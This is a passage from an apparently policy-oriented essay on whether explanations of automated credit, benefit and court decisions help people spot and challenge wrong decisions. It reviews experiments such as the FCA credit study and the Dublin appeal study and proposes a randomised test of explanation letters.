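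The best argument for a complex model is that it may treat more people correctly. Suppose a readable model wrongly refuses 60 out of every 1,000 reliable borrowers, and a complex one wrongly refuses 40. Insisting on the readable model denies 20 more people a loan they should have had, and an explanation may be little comfort to them. The argument is strong when the difference is that large, but for ordinary financial data it usually seems to be much smaller, so a lender that relies on this argument should have to show the difference on its own applicants. Where the data are letters or images, a readable model may not be a realistic alternative, and the lender could use the complex model to find relevant facts for an employee to check and weigh.

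The claim that a complex model "cannot be explained" is also too broad. However complex the lender's model is, the lender can remove the missed payment, run the model again and tell Lena truthfully whether she would have passed. So complexity is no excuse for refusing to find out whether the lender denied her the loan because of a mistake in her records. But the lender may be unable to give her an explanation she can use to plan, because nobody knows how the model's output will change when several things about her change at once. If a model that people can understand would have done the job about as well, the lender has a reason to stop using the complex one.

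## Whether explanations help people challenge decisions

Even a true and readable explanation may not get Marta her money back. People who defend the right on grounds of agency and fair procedure expect an explanation to help her get her benefits agency to correct its mistakes, while Metikoš and other critics fear that it might persuade her to give up. Researchers have begun to test these predictions.

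### Fewer appeals

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some were told how the AI worked in general, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release, reports the average responses on seven-point scales. Intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 among those told how the AI worked, and 4.33 among those told how it had reached its recommendation. Participants given an explanation were also more confident that the process was reliable (4.22, compared with 2.82 without one) and had more emotional trust in it (3.60, compared with 2.72).

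A court might welcome these figures, since people who understand a ruling can see when an appeal would be hopeless. Metikoš could cite the same figures as evidence that explanations pacify people.

The general explanation lowered people's intention to appeal almost as much as the specific one, although it gave them little information about whether a particular ruling was wrong. This slightly favors Metikoš. The researchers found that a feeling of respect accounted for 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust, and a losing party can feel respected without learning anything about her chances on appeal. People may still have concluded that the AI was more reliable than they had feared.

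In an experiment by Ansems, Van den Bos and Mak (2023), people who experienced a fair procedure trusted judges more, and were less inclined to protest against the ruling, than people who experienced an unfair one. The effect on trust was weaker, and not statistically significant, among participants who strongly attributed their result to external causes. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, reports two experiments in which people considered AI judges less fair than human ones. The gap was smaller when the AI judge gave people a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret.

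*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* points out that contesting a decision can serve people's dignity as well as correct errors, so feeling fairly treated may have some value even if no ruling changes. The Dublin results don't show that explanations serve dignity, though, because a false explanation could make someone feel just as respected, even though a court that misleads her about her own case isn't respecting her.

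### Which appeals disappear

To tell information from sedation, researchers need to know which decisions were wrong. Suppose an agency suspends payments to 1,000 people, 200 of them wrongly, and half of each group would appeal without an explanation. Two different explanations could then have these effects:

| | Appeals from the 200 wrongly suspended | Appeals from the other 800 | All appeals | Wrong suspensions left unchallenged |
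|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 100 | 400 | 500 | 100 |
| An explanation that informs | 180 | 120 | 300 | 20 |
| An explanation that sedates | 60 | 240 | 300 | 140 |

Each explanation reduces appeals from 500 to 300, so a study that only counted appeals would not show the difference between them. But compared with no explanation, 80 more people challenge a wrong suspension with the first and 40 fewer with the second.

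The success rate of appeals can also be misleading. If tribunals always decide correctly, 60 percent of appeals succeed with the informative explanation. A third explanation might discourage almost everyone, so that only 60 of the 200 wrongly suspended people and 40 of the correctly suspended appeal. The success rate would still be 60 percent, but 140 wrong suspensions would remain in place. Researchers therefore need to find out what shares of wrong and correct decisions people challenge, which requires examining the cases of people who never appealed.

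### Spotting a wrong refusal

Experiments make it easier to test whether explanations help people challenge wrong decisions, because the researchers decide which decisions are wrong. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, ran one for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine that five credit applications were their own, and to accept or challenge the lender's decision on each. The lender had correctly accepted one applicant, correctly rejected another and wrongly rejected three. Participants knew that the lender's algorithm could make mistakes, and they earned money for right answers.

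Each participant received one of four types of explanation, assigned at random:

- **Data list:** all the facts the algorithm could have used, where they came from, and the averages for past applicants
- **Factors:** only the facts it did use, how important each was, and whether it helped or hurt the application
- **Combination:** the factors, along with their sources and the averages
- **Combination with rule:** the same, plus the exact rule the algorithm had applied

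The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each rejection correctly:

| Rejection | Data list | Factors | Combination | Combination with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 94 | 95 | 93 | 93 |
| Wrong because of false data | 92 | 94 | 95 | 93 |
| Wrong because the algorithm relied on one fact | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Wrong because it ignored a relevant fact | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |

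In the case with false data, the explanation included a debt collection account that the applicant had never had. More than nine in ten participants in every group challenged the rejection, and the plain data list worked almost as well as the more elaborate explanations. This is encouraging for people like Marta, whose file contains a false entry about her brother.

In the other two cases, the data were correct but the algorithm used them badly. It rejected one applicant because of debt collection accounts, without considering that he earned £180,000 a year and was using only 11 percent of his available credit. It rejected another without considering an income of £280,000. Participants who saw the data list caught these mistakes most often, and those who saw the exact rule caught them least often.

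On average, participants with the data list challenged 73 percent of the three wrong rejections, and those who saw the rule challenged 61 percent. In both groups, 6 or 7 percent challenged the correct rejection. So showing the rule reduced justified challenges without reducing unjustified ones, which is worse than the sedating explanation in the example above.

Participants without the data list did not notice that they were doing worse. Among those with the list, 72 percent felt confident they could challenge a wrong decision, and 62 percent thought they had enough information. In the other groups, the share who felt confident was four to six percentage points higher, and the share who thought they had enough information was 12 to 16 points higher. If the researchers had surveyed only attitudes, they would have recommended the less effective explanations.

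Belton and colleagues suggest that when people see a rule, they check whether the lender followed it and stop asking whether the rule is any good. They did not design the experiment to test this, but if they are right, it would support Górski's view that people need a justification as well as an explanation.

Every group in the experiment received some explanation, so the results do not show that Marta would be better off with her one-sentence letter. It is also not obvious that all three rejections were wrong. The researchers classified a rejection as wrong if they predicted that the applicant would keep up the payments. A participant who accepted the rejection of the man earning £180,000 may have thought that lenders are entitled to be strict about debt collection.

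The participants also had advantages that Marta lacks. They could compare the explanation with a profile they knew to be correct, and they had only six facts to check. The sample letters in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) also told them they could challenge the decision if they had a valid reason. The false entry would probably be harder to find among dozens of sources. Belton and colleagues cite an earlier study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found a model's mistakes harder to detect when they had more information.

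Even with these letters, many participants misunderstood what the algorithm did. The algorithm flagged risky applications for an employee to review, but only 46 percent of participants who saw the data list chose this description. Among those who also saw the rule, about 34 percent did. Marta might make the same mistake and complain about a computer instead of asking her caseworker what he checked.

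Discrimination can be even harder to recognize. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal et al., 2024) compared models that used a protected characteristic directly with models that used a proxy for it. Explanations helped people detect direct bias but not indirect bias, and tended to make people agree more with biased predictions of both kinds. Telling people that the model was biased, or that the proxy was linked to the protected characteristic, helped with indirect bias. So a mother rejected because of a gap in her employment might not suspect discrimination even if the explanation mentioned the gap.

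### What lawyers think of the explanations

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey which found that only about a fifth of explanation methods had been tested in a user study. For the paper's own study, nine legal experts completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals as a follow-up. The experts played the part of an in-house lawyer at a bank that used a complex model, trained on German credit data, to decide on loans. They assessed several explanations of the loan decisions under the GDPR, including SHAP values, counterfactual explanations and simple decision rules.

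The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. Their opinions on whether the explanations complied with the GDPR were mixed, and State and colleagues could not say that any of the methods did. The experts' view of compliance depended closely on whether a customer could use the explanation to exercise her rights. The EU's Court of Justice was later concerned with much the same thing in *Dun & Bradstreet*, although the study was designed well before that decision, while the AI Act was still a draft.

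Nine people are too few to represent the legal profession, and they judged what a customer could do with an explanation rather than trying to win a case with one. The researchers also assumed that the bank explained its decisions voluntarily and honestly. Still, if specialists in AI and law struggle with these explanations, the average bank customer is unlikely to do better.

*How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) compares explanation methods with legal requirements in data protection, the duties of company directors and others who act on someone's behalf, and product safety and liability. It concludes that each field requires something different and that current methods do not fully satisfy any of them. It found the main weaknesses in whether explanations are correct and whether they indicate how far people can trust them. A 2026 systematic review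 by Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber found that most research meant to connect explainable AI with the law fails to do so, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

*Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) tries to make the comparison more systematic. A legal expert grouped the properties of explanations by type of legal requirement, and the researchers then ranked methods by how faithful, robust and complex their explanations are. The ranking could help a bank choose software, but a method could do well on all three properties and still produce explanations that customers can't use, as the exact rule in the FCA experiment suggests.

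### Outside the laboratory

People who seek an explanation do not always get one they can use. CK won her case against the credit agency in 2019 and still received nothing useful. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Dexe and colleagues, 2022) examined how companies respond to ordinary customers. Volunteers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden asked 26 insurers how they set premiums, and the answers had omissions and other shortcomings. The study examined the quality of the answers, so it does not show whether better ones would have helped anyone get a lower premium.

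An organization can give a poor explanation in good faith. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, by Piernot and Ana Jankov, points out that the organization with the duty to explain often lacks the evidence to do so.

Little evidence also exists on what happens to people after an automated system has dealt with their case. *Artificial intelligence & justice* (Sargeant, 2026) reviewed the research on administrative, civil and family justice in the UK and mapped 45 tools in use or development. It found no study of how AI affected people when it helped to sort, advise on or decide their cases in the UK justice system. Evaluations mostly recorded whether staff thought the tools saved time and whether they liked the results. None tested whether human oversight works, although official guidance treats it as the main safeguard. The review did not cover banks or employers, or measure how often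 companies answer requests for explanations.

None of the studies described here measures how often people who receive a real explanation get a wrong decision reversed, or compares them with people who receive none. Ordinary appeal statistics cannot show whether explanations help, because people who appeal may have stronger cases than those who don't, or more time, or a relative who knows the law. If 70 percent of appeals succeeded, explanations might have helped people recognize mistakes, or only people with overwhelming evidence might have appealed.

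Some people are also less able than others to bring a challenge. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by members of both houses of the UK Parliament, says that people often don't know AI is affecting them, and that gaps in regulation leave some without redress. Many people who have challenged automated decisions had help. Kyle Behm's father was a retired lawyer, and a human rights group took the French Uber drivers' complaints to the regulator. Sargeant adds that the people with the least access to justice are probably also the least visible in legal data, because many of their problems never reach an adviser or a court. Even a high success rate among recorded challenges would therefore be weak evidence of how useful explanations are to most claimants.

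Marta's agency could test whether explanations help people challenge decisions by randomly dividing the people whose payments it suspends into three groups. One group would receive the current one-sentence letter, another an individual explanation, and the third an explanation and a free adviser, as Vredenburgh proposes. After a fixed period, independent officials would re-examine every suspension, including those nobody had challenged, and correct any mistakes. They would have to ask claimants about their circumstances, since Marta's file, for example, doesn't show that her brother has moved out.

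The agency could then compare how many wrong suspensions each group had challenged, how many correct ones, and how long people had gone without money. It could also check whether explanations helped people who had no adviser. The third group would show how much the adviser adds, which matters because most people who receive an explanation have to use it alone. The experiment would also test the critics' alternative by measuring how many mistakes a careful second look corrects when the claimant never complained.
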